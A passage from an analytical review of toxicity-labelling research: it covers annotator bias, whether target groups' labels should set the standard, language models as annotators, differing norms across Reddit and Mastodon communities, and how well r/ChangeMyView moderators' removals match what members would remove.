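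Lee and colleagues, however, recruited annotators through one company for Singapore, another for the United States, and a third for South Africa, Britain and Australia. Singapore's labels were the most unusual of the five countries', and this may be partly because of the kind of person who works for that company rather than Singaporean culture.

### When annotators don't know the dialect

African American English is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined how crowdworkers had labelled it in two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and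 with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

Classifiers learned the pattern. One that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. Google's Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, 95%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found a bias against the dialect in every one.

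These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They collected five new labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was prompted to think about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the tweet said that it could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those prompted to think about race. The race prompt also reduced the share of workers who said that they themselves were offended, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

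About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if even part of the effect is real, the developer can improve some labels by telling annotators more about the comment, without changing who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on the experiment as evidence that part of the problem comes from the labelling rather than the tweets. Replacing crowdworkers with experts may help less than expected, since *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which the two groups showed similar biases.

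### Identity and attitudes

In the main survey by Kumar and colleagues, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments, though the researchers had chosen many that they expected people to disagree about.

They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment as toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important (compared with unimportant), and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. They were only 1.13 times as high for members of ethnic minorities, and men and women did not differ significantly. An odds ratio of 1.64 would raise a 30% chance of calling something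 toxic to about 41%, which is a noticeable difference but leaves a great deal of overlap between groups. Devout participants and LGBTQ+ participants were both stricter than average, but they may well have been strict about different comments, which these ratios can't show.

An annotator's identity might matter mainly because it goes along with certain beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English, and five that merely contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and values, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs.

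For the anti-Black posts, attitudes predicted the ratings much better than race did. Participants with more racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less racist (r = −0.57), and differences in those beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Black participants found the posts somewhat more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

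Part of the correlation with racist beliefs is unsurprising. The questions measure, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. But a developer who wants a classifier to catch such posts still has a problem, because a pool with many of these annotators will label the posts harmless.

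The results for African American English are much weaker. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in the dialect, and racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating them as racist. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative participants rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Some evidence therefore suggests that political attitudes affect how people judge the dialect, but a developer could not count on getting different labels for it just by hiring more Black annotators.

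In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) hired annotators by identity on a large scale. They formed one pool of African American annotators, one of LGBTQ annotators and a control pool of people who were neither, all in the United States. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had selected two thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the two groups.

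Overall, the pools gave very similar ratings. The odds that the control pool would rate a comment as toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But similar averages can hide differences that cancel out. On more than 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the control pool and an identity pool were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. All five African American annotators, but none of the control annotators, called a comment toxic that said a news story had failed to mention that the killer was Black and the victims white. The pattern was reversed for a sarcastic comment predicting that people would call a man who shot two police officers mentally ill rather than a terrorist "because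 he's white".

It's hard to know how much of that 12% is due to identity. Goyal and colleagues did not report how often two panels of five from the *same* pool would be a point apart, and chance would also produce gaps in both directions. The better evidence is that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those with equal averages. This suggests that a developer could reserve specialised annotators for comments about their group, where they are more likely to make a difference.

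None of the three pools' labels produced a classifier that was clearly best. The researchers scored each classifier by how often it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences about hate speech, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did so 79% of the time, the control pool's 75% and the African American pool's 71%. On ordinary news comments, the African American pool's classifier scored highest and the LGBTQ pool's lowest. Other annotators had already labeled the test sets, so a high score mainly shows that a pool agreed with those annotators.

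### ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset and pair of classifiers from July 2025, is the most thorough attempt to let target groups decide the labels. It covers eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Its 2,520 starting statements come from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of machine-written remarks about minorities. The language model GPT-4o then wrote two short Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one benign. For example, "All asians love kung fu movies" might appear under a post by somebody who wonders whether the claim is true. Discarding implausible conversations left 6,822 posts, 4,302 of them with context.

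The 828 annotators were recruited in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Three people from the target group and three from outside it rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the target group, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

Outsiders and members of the target group gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders called posts toxic more often than the target group did, particularly posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. In the 100-member example, the target group was stricter than everyone else, but a developer can't assume this. Outsiders who try to be considerate may flag things that the people concerned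 don't mind.

Suvarna and colleagues treat the 27.5% as a sign of how much community membership matters, but two panels of three will often disagree whoever is on them. Suppose that 80% of annotators would give the same label on every post, with no difference between the target group and outsiders. Two panels of three would still reach different verdicts on about 19% of posts, or about 26% if only 75% of annotators agreed. Nobody knows the true splits, and the researchers report no comparison with random panels like the one for CREHate, so membership could account for a fairly small share of the disagreement. The consistent direction of the disagreement for some groups is more convincing, since chance would not make outsiders systematically stricter about women and more lenient about Asian people. The differences in ratings were also statistically significant.

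Suvarna and colleagues then trained two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on the target groups' labels for about 90% of the posts. They tested the models on the remaining 669 posts, again using the target groups' labels as the ground truth.

| Model | Accuracy on the test posts |
|---|---|
| Llama trained on ModelCitizens | 75.2% |
| Gemma trained on ModelCitizens | 74.7% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 69.7% |
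| Llama before this training | 64.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% |
| Perspective API | 58.6% |

The gain of 10.9 percentage points over the untrained Llama is substantial, and a small model that anyone can download beat the best commercial model in the comparison by 5.5 points. On posts with context, the lead was about nine points. Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones. For comparison with the lower scores, a program that called every post harmless would score around 60%, because only about 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic.

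The trained models had an advantage, however, because they were trained on posts of the same kind, with labels collected in the same way. On three other collections, the trained Llama scored about two to four points higher than the original on F1, which combines how many toxic posts a model catches with how often its flags are right. The improvement also varied by target group. GPT-o4-mini remained ahead on posts about Black people, with 74.6% to the trained Llama's 71.8%.

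### Should the target group's labels be the gold standard?

Suvarna and colleagues argue that the target group's labels should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity. To support this, they trained Llama on different labels. It scored 75.2% with target groups' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of target groups and outsiders, and 72.3% with outsiders' labels.

The gap between the target groups' labels and the merged ones is 0.3 points, or about two of the 669 posts, which is too small to show which labels are better for training. The gap between the target groups' labels and the outsiders' is about 19 posts, which is more suggestive. But the researchers scored all three models against the target groups' labels, which favours the model trained on labels from the same people. To show that the target groups' labels are more correct, the researchers would need an independent way to judge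 correctness, and it isn't obvious what this could be.

Other arguments support the claim better than these scores do. Members of the target group are the people the comment may hurt, and they are more likely to recognise a coded insult or a friendly use of a slur. If annotators are asked how toxic a post would be to Muslims, Muslims also have direct evidence about the answer, while other people have to guess. It therefore makes sense to treat the target group's view as the ground truth for a classifier that is supposed to predict toxicity to that group.

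It would still be hard to learn the target group's view from three people. If 80% of the group considers a post toxic, the majority vote of three random members will match the group's majority about 90% of the time, but if only 60% do, it will match about 65% of the time. Close splits may be common. When Chance and colleagues asked members of targeted groups about reclaimed slurs, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

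The three people may also be unlike the rest of their group. In ModelCitizens, 90% of the Jewish annotators were men, and 93% of the annotators who represented women were Christian. One post in the dataset tells women that they should not wear a hijab because it is "a symbol of oppression". The dataset lists the post's target group as Muslims, and two thirds of the Muslim annotators were men. The post is presumably about Muslim women in particular, and they could easily have been outvoted. Dividing the group further would help with this post, but it would leave fewer annotators to represent each subgroup.

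A community's moderators may instead want to know whether a comment breaks the community's norms. Lebanese people who have never visited r/RoastMe may have a strong claim to be heard about whether it *should* allow the joke about Allam's face, yet know little about whether its norms do. ModelCitizens can't settle such cases because its statements and conversations are machine-written and belong to no real community. I would therefore accept the target group's labels as the gold standard for harm to that group, given enough sufficiently varied annotators, but not for violations in general.

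### From the group's average to the person

The results so far compare groups, and predictions about individuals based on them can be wrong. In the 100-member example, suppose we predict that everyone in the target group will call the comment a violation and that nobody else will. We would be wrong about 20 members, six in the target group and fourteen outside it. Predicting "no violation" for everyone would be wrong about 38, so using group membership helps, but it still gives the wrong answer for one member in five. Assuming that a person holds the view typical of their group is a form of the ecological fallacy.

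Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership adds when a model also learns from each annotator's own ratings. They used part of Kumar and colleagues' data, with 5,002 annotators and about 22 ratings from each. Their basic model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added a layer for each group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34. As a control, a third version assigned annotators to groups at random.

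Adding the real groups to the model made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups. Because random groups did about as well, even the slight gains from real groups probably came from making the model bigger.

Identity may still affect ratings. Past ratings already reflect whatever influence a person's background has on them, so information about the person's group may have added nothing new for the model. Demographic information might still improve a developer's guesses about someone who has provided no earlier labels. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect groups to matter more for comments about those groups, but their data covered toxicity in general. They tested only one trait at a time, and being a woman may affect a person's judgements differently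 depending on her age or religion.

Kumar and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a simpler method, choosing the Perspective API score above which a comment should count as unwanted. A separate cutoff for each person raised accuracy from 37% to an average of 68%. Separate cutoffs for demographic groups raised it to 44% at best, for age groups. The individual cutoffs had an unfair advantage, because each person rated only 20 comments and a cutoff fitted to so few answers also fits some of their random variation. But the difference is large, and it agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a person's own answers are more informative about them than their demographic group is.

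Even the majority view in a whole pool of annotators represents few of them well. Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, studied 4,301 people who had labelled comments from Wikipedia. After the researchers removed 50 likely spammers, only 0.09% of the workers, or about four people, had agreed with the majority every time. This is a strict test, since one careless click is enough to fail it. But a classifier that reproduced every majority label would still contradict nearly every annotator at least once.

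Xu and Jurgens cite 2024 research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. Together with Sap and colleagues' results on attitudes, this suggests that developers who want a varied panel should ask annotators about their beliefs as well as their backgrounds, though few datasets record either.

### Language models as annotators

A thousand answers from one language model are rather like answers from a thousand annotators recruited from a single pool. Averaging them removes the random variation between answers but leaves whatever bias they share. So although a model can label comments far more cheaply than people can, it does not fully make up for having too few annotators.

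Lee and colleagues measured such a bias in GPT-4 in 2023. Its labels matched those of the American panels on 80.6% of posts and those of the Singaporean panels on 74.7%. Greater disagreement among the Singaporean annotators does not fully explain the gap, because on posts where all five annotators from a country had agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its match with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a prompt with more information about the country might have worked better than one that only named it.

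Researchers also prompt models to answer as a particular annotator would, for instance a retired Christian woman from Texas. If this worked, a developer could assemble a panel of any size and make-up without recruiting anyone. In their 2026 survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens doubt that it does. They report that such descriptions account for only a small part of the variation in people's labels, that the results change a good deal with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, and that the answers can reproduce stereotypes. Models also tend to disagree with one another less than people do. We might expect this from the ecological fallacy, because a model given only a person's demographic traits has little to use except what it has learned about people with those traits.

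Letting models reason before they answer has had mixed results. In one 2026 study that Xu and Jurgens cite, step-by-step reasoning helped some models predict how much people would disagree. In another, long reasoning mostly affected which answer the model chose and did little to get the proportions of different answers right.

Training a model on real people's labels and demographic details may be more promising, but the available evidence is consistent with the earlier finding. According to Xu and Jurgens, a 2025 study by Orlikowski and others found that such models seemed to learn more about the individual annotators in the data than about patterns that hold across their demographic groups. A model could therefore be fairly good at predicting the labels of the women in its training data but poor at predicting those of other women.

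## How norms differ from one community to the next

The more norms a platform's communities share, the less a developer needs to collect separate labels for each one. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied what moderators across Reddit had removed. They found macro norms, which moderators enforced in almost every subreddit they studied, meso norms, which held in a group of subreddits, and micro norms, which held in only one.

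### One hundred classifiers

From May 2016 to March 2017, the researchers saved Reddit's public comments as people posted them, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove a comment's replies along with it. This left 2.8 million removed comments from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

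For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments. Each classifier predicted whether its subreddit's moderators would remove the comment if it were posted there, so a comment removed from r/nba also got predictions for r/science, r/funny and 97 other subreddits. Comparing the removed comments directly would have grouped the subreddits by subject, since a rude comment in r/nba is still about basketball.

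To find macro norms, the researchers took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. For meso and micro norms, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions and looked for comments that one group would remove and the rest would keep. This produced six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits, and four subreddits didn't fit into any group. Software sorted the comments at each level into topics, and three annotators read examples from each topic and named the norm the comments seemed to break. They identified 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms, but could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

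| Level | Where moderators enforced the norm | What they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Nearly all 100 subreddits | Racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, abuse of moderators |
| Meso | r/science, r/AskHistorians and 20 others | Attempts at jokes |
| Meso | r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool | Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants |
| Micro | r/askscience | Theories half-remembered from high school |
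| Micro | r/creepyPMs, a support forum | Arguing with the person who posted |

In two of the groups, moderators removed comments that only said thank you, perhaps because these clutter a long discussion. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation in only three subreddits. The other 97 may also have removed such comments, since the macro norm against racist slurs would cover the crudest examples, and a simple classifier may have missed hostility expressed in ordinary words.

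The macro norms are the most reliable of these findings, partly because Reddit's own policy bans several of the same things. The other findings depend more heavily on the classifiers, which were not very accurate. Their average F1 score was 71%, and a program that flagged every comment would have scored 67% on the same balanced test. One supposed meso norm is a ban on "excessive hedging", illustrated by a comment that begins "maybe that is how you interpreted it" and then suggests that the writer meant something else. Moderators of 43 subreddits were probably removing quarrels in which people used such phrases, rather than objecting to the hedging itself.

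Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, built similar classifiers for 97 of the same subreddits. One of the researchers read 200 comments that at least 90 of the classifiers would have removed, and judged that only 28% broke a macro norm. The proportion was probably higher among Chandrasekharan and colleagues' comments, all of which had been removed. Even so, agreement among nearly all the classifiers is weaker evidence of a shared norm than it appears.

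### What removals cannot show

A norm that nobody breaks leaves no removals, so a method that infers norms from removals may miss the ones members follow most faithfully. Chandrasekharan and colleagues give the example of television spoilers, which many subreddits might forbid without ever having had to remove one. A classifier trained on such a subreddit's removals would not flag a spoiler. The researchers also looked for micro norms only in the four subreddits that fitted no group, so they would have missed any specific to the other 96.

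Moderators can't remove violations they don't see, so a violation that nobody reports looks the same in the data as an acceptable comment. Park and colleagues estimate that 6.25% of the comments left up in 2016–17 broke a macro norm. If so, about the same share of the comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues used as examples of acceptable behaviour were probably violations.

A removal also does not come with a reason. The researchers could not see the surrounding conversation or tell a human moderator's decision from AutoModerator's. An outdated list of banned words would therefore look like a norm, even if the moderators had forgotten about it.

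### What communities write down

Written rules can cover behaviour that nobody has tried yet, and anyone can read them. For *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (2018), Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues read whatever rules they found in 1,000 subreddits drawn at random from the 10,000 most popular. Only 523 had any, with an average of about seven each. The researchers also used a classifier to search 100,000 subreddits, many of them barely active, and found rules in about a quarter.

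Few communities had copied their rules from others, as only 3% of the rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit. Some rules were specific to one community, such as r/otterable's "Your post must contain otters." A subreddit's subject was a better guide to its rules than its size. More than half of the art subreddits with rules had one about copyright, compared with a tenth of all subreddits with rules. Two thirds of the political subreddits with rules had one against hate speech, compared with a fifth overall. The political figure is rough because the sample included only 17 political subreddits, and not all of them had rules.

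Only 24% of the subreddits with rules had one about harassment, yet Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that moderators removed personal attacks in almost all the subreddits they studied. Although the two studies sampled different subreddits, a missing rule is poor evidence of a missing norm. Moderators may think a rule against harassment is too obvious to write down, or they may rely on Reddit's sitewide policy. An annotator given only a community's own rules would often miss the norms it shares with other communities.

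Mastodon has no sitewide policy, so each server sets its own rules. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers, which ranged in size from one user to more than two million. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were still the main concerns at every size. A server with ten times as many users had on average 34% more rules, and those rules were noticeably harder to read.

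A Mastodon server's subject made little difference to its rules, unlike on Reddit. This is probably because a subreddit exists to discuss something, so many of its rules specify which posts belong there. A Mastodon server hosts people's accounts, which they use to talk about all sorts of things. Servers also exchange posts with one another and can cut off a server that tolerates abuse, which gives administrators a reason to ban hate speech whatever their users' interests. Some differences may also have been missed because Muralidharan and colleagues had a language model sort the rules into 19 topics, and two rules against harassment would be put under the same topic even if the administrators meant quite different things by the word.

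### Copying the neighbours' rules

Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, studied how rules spread between subreddits. They collected rule pages from 2011 to 2023 for 2,281 subreddits from the Internet Archive, and used a language model to sort the rules into twelve categories. For each month, they estimated what made a subreddit more likely to adopt a kind of rule that another subreddit already had.

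Growth was the most consistent predictor of rule adoption, since larger subreddits adopted more rules of every kind regardless of what neighbouring subreddits did. Subreddits that shared moderators also tended to adopt each other's rules about staying on topic, so two communities may have similar rules because the same volunteer helps run both.

Subreddits on similar subjects were more likely to copy each other's content rules, which cover hate speech, politics, off-topic posts and sexual or gory material. They were slightly less likely to copy each other's social rules, which cover harassment, publishing people's private information, advertising and a miscellaneous category.

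One possible explanation is that social norms mark a community's identity. Two subreddits about the same video game have to keep out much the same irrelevant material, so each can use the other's content rules. But one may be proud of its bluntness and the other of its kindness, and members may tell the two apart by this difference. If the blunt subreddit adopted the kind one's social norms, it would lose what makes it distinctive.

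Van Koevering and colleagues don't go this far. They attribute the copying of content rules to shared problems, and argue that subreddits competing for the same users try to differ from one another. Their evidence is that subreddits with many users in common were less likely to adopt each other's rules on seven of the nineteen measures, and not significantly more likely on any. This is compatible with the identity explanation, but a subreddit could also set itself apart to attract users, without its members caring much about the difference.

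The effects are also small. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the odds of copying a content rule by about 5% and lowered the odds of copying a social rule by about 3%. The social category is also mixed, since it includes bans on advertising, which have little to do with members' sense of identity. A simpler explanation is that every community needs a rule against harassment, whatever its subject. That would explain why similarity doesn't help social rules spread, but not why it seems to hinder them. The identity explanation is therefore plausible but largely untested, and testing it would mean asking moderators why they rejected a rule. If it is right, a developer who borrows labels from a community on the same subject should trust them more for identifying off-topic posts than rude ones.

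### The same rule with different results

Communities can share a rule and still enforce different norms. Suppose r/ChangeMyView and r/creepyPMs both had the rule "be respectful". People post in r/ChangeMyView to hear why they are wrong, so a polite but thorough rebuttal would be welcome there. Moderators of r/creepyPMs, however, seem to remove comments that argue with the original poster or point out the poster's faults. Van Koevering and colleagues acknowledge that communities whose rules fall into the same category may enforce quite different norms.

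Norms about politics differ more sharply. One of Chandrasekharan and colleagues' eight macro norms was against "opposing political views around Donald Trump". Moderators in one subreddit removed attacks on Trump's supporters, while moderators in another removed attacks on his critics. If we describe the norm as "don't attack our side", the two communities share it, but they would give opposite labels to the same comment. Whether a norm counts as macro therefore depends partly on how generally we describe it. Park and colleagues later replaced this one with a norm against inflammatory political claims from either side, which is easier for an outsider to apply but isn't quite what the moderators had been enforcing.

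A community may also permit what a macro norm forbids. r/RoastMe allows personal attacks on people who ask for them, and Park and colleagues note that some of the subreddits they studied deliberately allow vulgar or sexual comments. But their trained annotators judged each comment only by the eight macro norms, regardless of subreddit. By this standard, moderators removed only about 5% of violations in 2016–17 and 11% in December 2020. Among the comments left up in 2016–17, the share that violated a macro norm ranged from 0.9% in r/AskHistorians to 14.5% in r/politics.

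Local permission explains some of this, but probably not most of it. When Park and colleagues excluded the 17 subreddits devoted to politics or adult content, 5.26% of the remaining comments were violations, compared with 6.25% overall. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer violations, which suggests that many violations stay up because nobody gets to them. But we can't tell whether moderators allowed a particular comment or missed it just because it is still up. A developer may therefore record an oversight as a norm by treating the comment as acceptable, or overrule the community by treating it as a violation. Park and colleagues warn that a platform-wide measure could unfairly make minority communities look worse because their norms are different.

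### Who belongs to the community?

To say that a comment breaks a community's norms, we need some idea of who the community is. Most subreddits let anyone read, vote and comment, so the community could mean everyone who subscribes, everyone who comments, or only the regulars.

Whether a comment is labeled a violation can depend on whose opinions count. For example, a subreddit might have 200 regulars and 1,000 occasional commenters. If 70% of the regulars and 40% of the occasional commenters consider a comment a violation, it is a violation by the regulars' majority view but not by the majority view of the whole group, since only 540 of the 1,200 people, or 45%, consider it one.

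Votes don't reliably show a community's norms, because they come from whoever happens to be reading, as Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) point out in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*. They studied 305,000 comments from ten subreddits on six crises between India and Pakistan. Nationality would also be a poor substitute for membership, because a developer who hired Indian annotators to stand in for r/india would be asking a different group of people. During the fighting of May 2025, one well-received comment in r/india criticised India's government for failing to evacuate villagers. Khare and colleagues treat a subreddit's alignment with a country as a fact about the subreddit, not about the people who post there.

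Many people also belong to several communities and behave differently in each. Khare and colleagues followed 1,560 people who commented both in their usual group of subreddits and outside it. Outside those subreddits, these people expressed opposition to the other side more often, though slightly fewer of their comments attacked a person or group. The study didn't measure what these people considered a violation, but their judgements could easily vary in the same way. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on what people expect of one another in a particular group. Someone could therefore call an insult a violation in one subreddit and accept it in another without contradicting themselves, so survey questions have to specify the subreddit.

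Her account also suggests drawing the boundary around people who know what the others expect and prefer to comply as long as the others expect it. This would include many who read without ever posting. Khare and colleagues cite research in which newcomers to unusually toxic or civil political subreddits nearly matched the local tone in their first comments. Presumably they had either picked up the norms by reading or chosen a place that suited them. Someone who follows a link from elsewhere and votes once would not count.

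But this definition leaves out people the norms have driven away. If a forum's jokes about women have made most of its women leave, the remaining members may sincerely agree that the jokes break no norm. They would be right about the forum's current norms, but the people who objected most strongly would have had no say. Counting former members would include those women, but it would also include people who left because they wanted to be crueller than the moderators allowed.

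Norms also change over time. In 2010 the only visible rule on r/sports was a request not to vote down opinions people disagreed with. Van Koevering and colleagues found 2,691 occasions on which a subreddit replaced at least half of its rulebook, judged by the kinds of rules in it. Moves towards heavier regulation outnumbered moves towards lighter regulation by about three to two. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) reports that communities' opinions of their governance improved when moderators added rules, but the improvement typically faded after about six months.

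Written rules can also stay the same while the membership changes. Many people moved to Mastodon after Twitter was sold in October 2022. Muralidharan and colleagues could recover the old rules of 60 servers, and only 11 of those servers had changed them by the following January. The newcomers may have accepted the existing norms, or the administrators may not yet have written down the new ones.

A label needs to specify a date as well as a community. The subreddit r/The_Donald contributed more than 184,000 removed comments to Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data, the most of any subreddit. r/The_Donald no longer exists, but a classifier trained on those comments would still predict what its moderators would have removed in 2016.

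## Whether moderators speak for their members

Anyone who infers a community's norms from its removals, or trains a classifier on them, assumes that moderators remove what members object to. This is convenient because moderators leave a record of their judgements and most members don't. But members might reject the moderators' rules, or accept the rules and disagree about which comments break them.

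### What members of r/ChangeMyView would remove

Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of disagreement in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*. They asked the moderators of 20 large subreddits for access to private moderation records, and only the r/ChangeMyView moderators agreed in full. The researchers saved about 441,000 comments from the summer and autumn of 2021, with the reports and moderator actions on each. The following spring they sent survey links to 8,376 people who had commented on the subreddit, and 798 adults in the United States completed the survey.

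Each participant saw five reported comments, along with the surrounding post. They said whether they would remove each comment as a moderator, and whether they thought the real moderators would. Two people judged each of the survey's 1,876 comments. After these judgments, participants tried to pick the subreddit's five rules out of a list of ten, rated their support for the real ones, and went through the comments again to mark which rules applied. The survey could therefore separate support for a rule from support for how moderators apply it.

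Every rule except the one against accusing people of bad faith got a support rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 from more than 70% of participants. Participants were much less supportive of removing the comments that other members had reported under those rules.

| Rule | Average support (out of 5) | Both members would remove the comment | One would remove it, one would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct replies must challenge the poster's view or ask for clarification | 4.5 | 13% | 43% |
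| 2. No rudeness or hostility | 4.1 | 23% | 37% |
| 3. No accusations of bad faith | 3.5 | 10% | 28% |
| 4. Award a "delta" for a changed view and nothing else | 4.5 | 4% | 15% |
| 5. Comments must contribute something meaningful | 4.1 | 15% | 32% |

(A delta is a point that members give to somebody who has changed their mind. In the remaining cases, both members would have kept the comment or at least one was unsure.)

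The moderators were much stricter than the participants. They removed 80% of the comments reported under Rule 1. Participants predicted that the moderators would remove 39%, and would have removed slightly fewer themselves. The gap was smaller for rudeness and bad faith. Rule 4 was an exception because moderators usually warn first.

Koshy and colleagues also estimated, for each rule, the correlation between what moderators did with a comment and how likely members were to want it removed. A correlation of 1 would mean the two matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The estimates ranged from about 0.15 for Rule 1 to 0.45 for Rule 4. The lower figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.27.

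### What the correlation means for a model

Suppose, in round numbers close to those for Rule 1, that moderators remove 80 of 100 reported comments and members would remove 40. If we treat the members as having a single verdict on each comment, a correlation of 0.15 looks like this:

| | Members would remove | Members would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators removed | 35 | 45 |
| Moderators kept | 5 | 15 |

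The moderators removed 35 of the 40 comments that members wanted gone, but they removed so many comments overall that they would have removed 32 of those 40 even if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. A model that copied the moderators perfectly would agree with the members on 50 of the 100 comments.

A developer could make the model more lenient by raising the score at which it removes a comment, but it would still often remove different comments than the members would. If the model removed 40 comments, it would be about as strict as the members. But if its correlation with their verdicts stayed at 0.15, about 20 of the 40 would be comments that members wanted removed, compared with 16 if the 40 were chosen at random and about 27 if the correlation were 0.45.

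These figures apply only to reported comments. Across the whole subreddit, a model trained on removals would agree with members far more often, because neither moderators nor members would remove most of what people post. But most of that agreement would be about comments that nobody had considered removing, and a moderation model is useful only if it handles the contested ones well.

Some of the mismatch may also come from inconsistency among the moderators. In a pilot, four of the subreddit's 19 moderators judged 134 comments, almost none of which they had handled before. They disagreed with the recorded decision in 26% of cases, only slightly less often than members who saw the same comments (30%). Pairs of moderators gave opposite answers about 15% of the time, compared with 28% for pairs of members. The pilot was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusual cases. Still,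 if moderators' decisions depend partly on who was on duty, no group's opinions could correlate very highly with them, even if everyone held the same norms.

### A violation that members would leave up

Participants became much stricter once they saw the rules. They marked a rule as applying to a comment far more often than they had said they would remove it, and at a rate closer to the moderators' removal rate (again except for Rule 4). But the correlation between their judgments and the moderators' actual decisions did not rise significantly.

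The two questions also differ in meaning, because a member may think that a comment breaks a rule and still want it left up, perhaps with a warning. A few participants wrote in such milder penalties, and the analysis counted anyone who was unsure as not wanting removal. A removal therefore combines a judgment that a comment broke a rule with a decision to punish it. A model trained on removals learns when moderators punish, so it will miss violations that get only a warning, as Rule 4 violations usually do.

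Participants' guesses about the moderators were almost the same as their own opinions, with a correlation of 0.89. They seem to have had little other information to base their guesses on, even though the moderators publish detailed guidelines and explain most removals. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so members can read the explanation for a removal but not the comment itself. The survey didn't ask participants what they thought *other members* would say, so on Bicchieri's account of norms, it measured personal beliefs rather than members' expectations of one another, which could be different.

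People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Participants had posted a median of four comments on r/ChangeMyView in the previous month, compared with nine among everyone who received a link, and they had older accounts. Koshy and colleagues corrected for such differences using multilevel regression and poststratification, which hardly changed the results. They modelled how answers varied with account age, activity, past removals and experience as a moderator, then used the model to predict the answers of a group with the same mix of these traits as a random sample of the people they had contacted.

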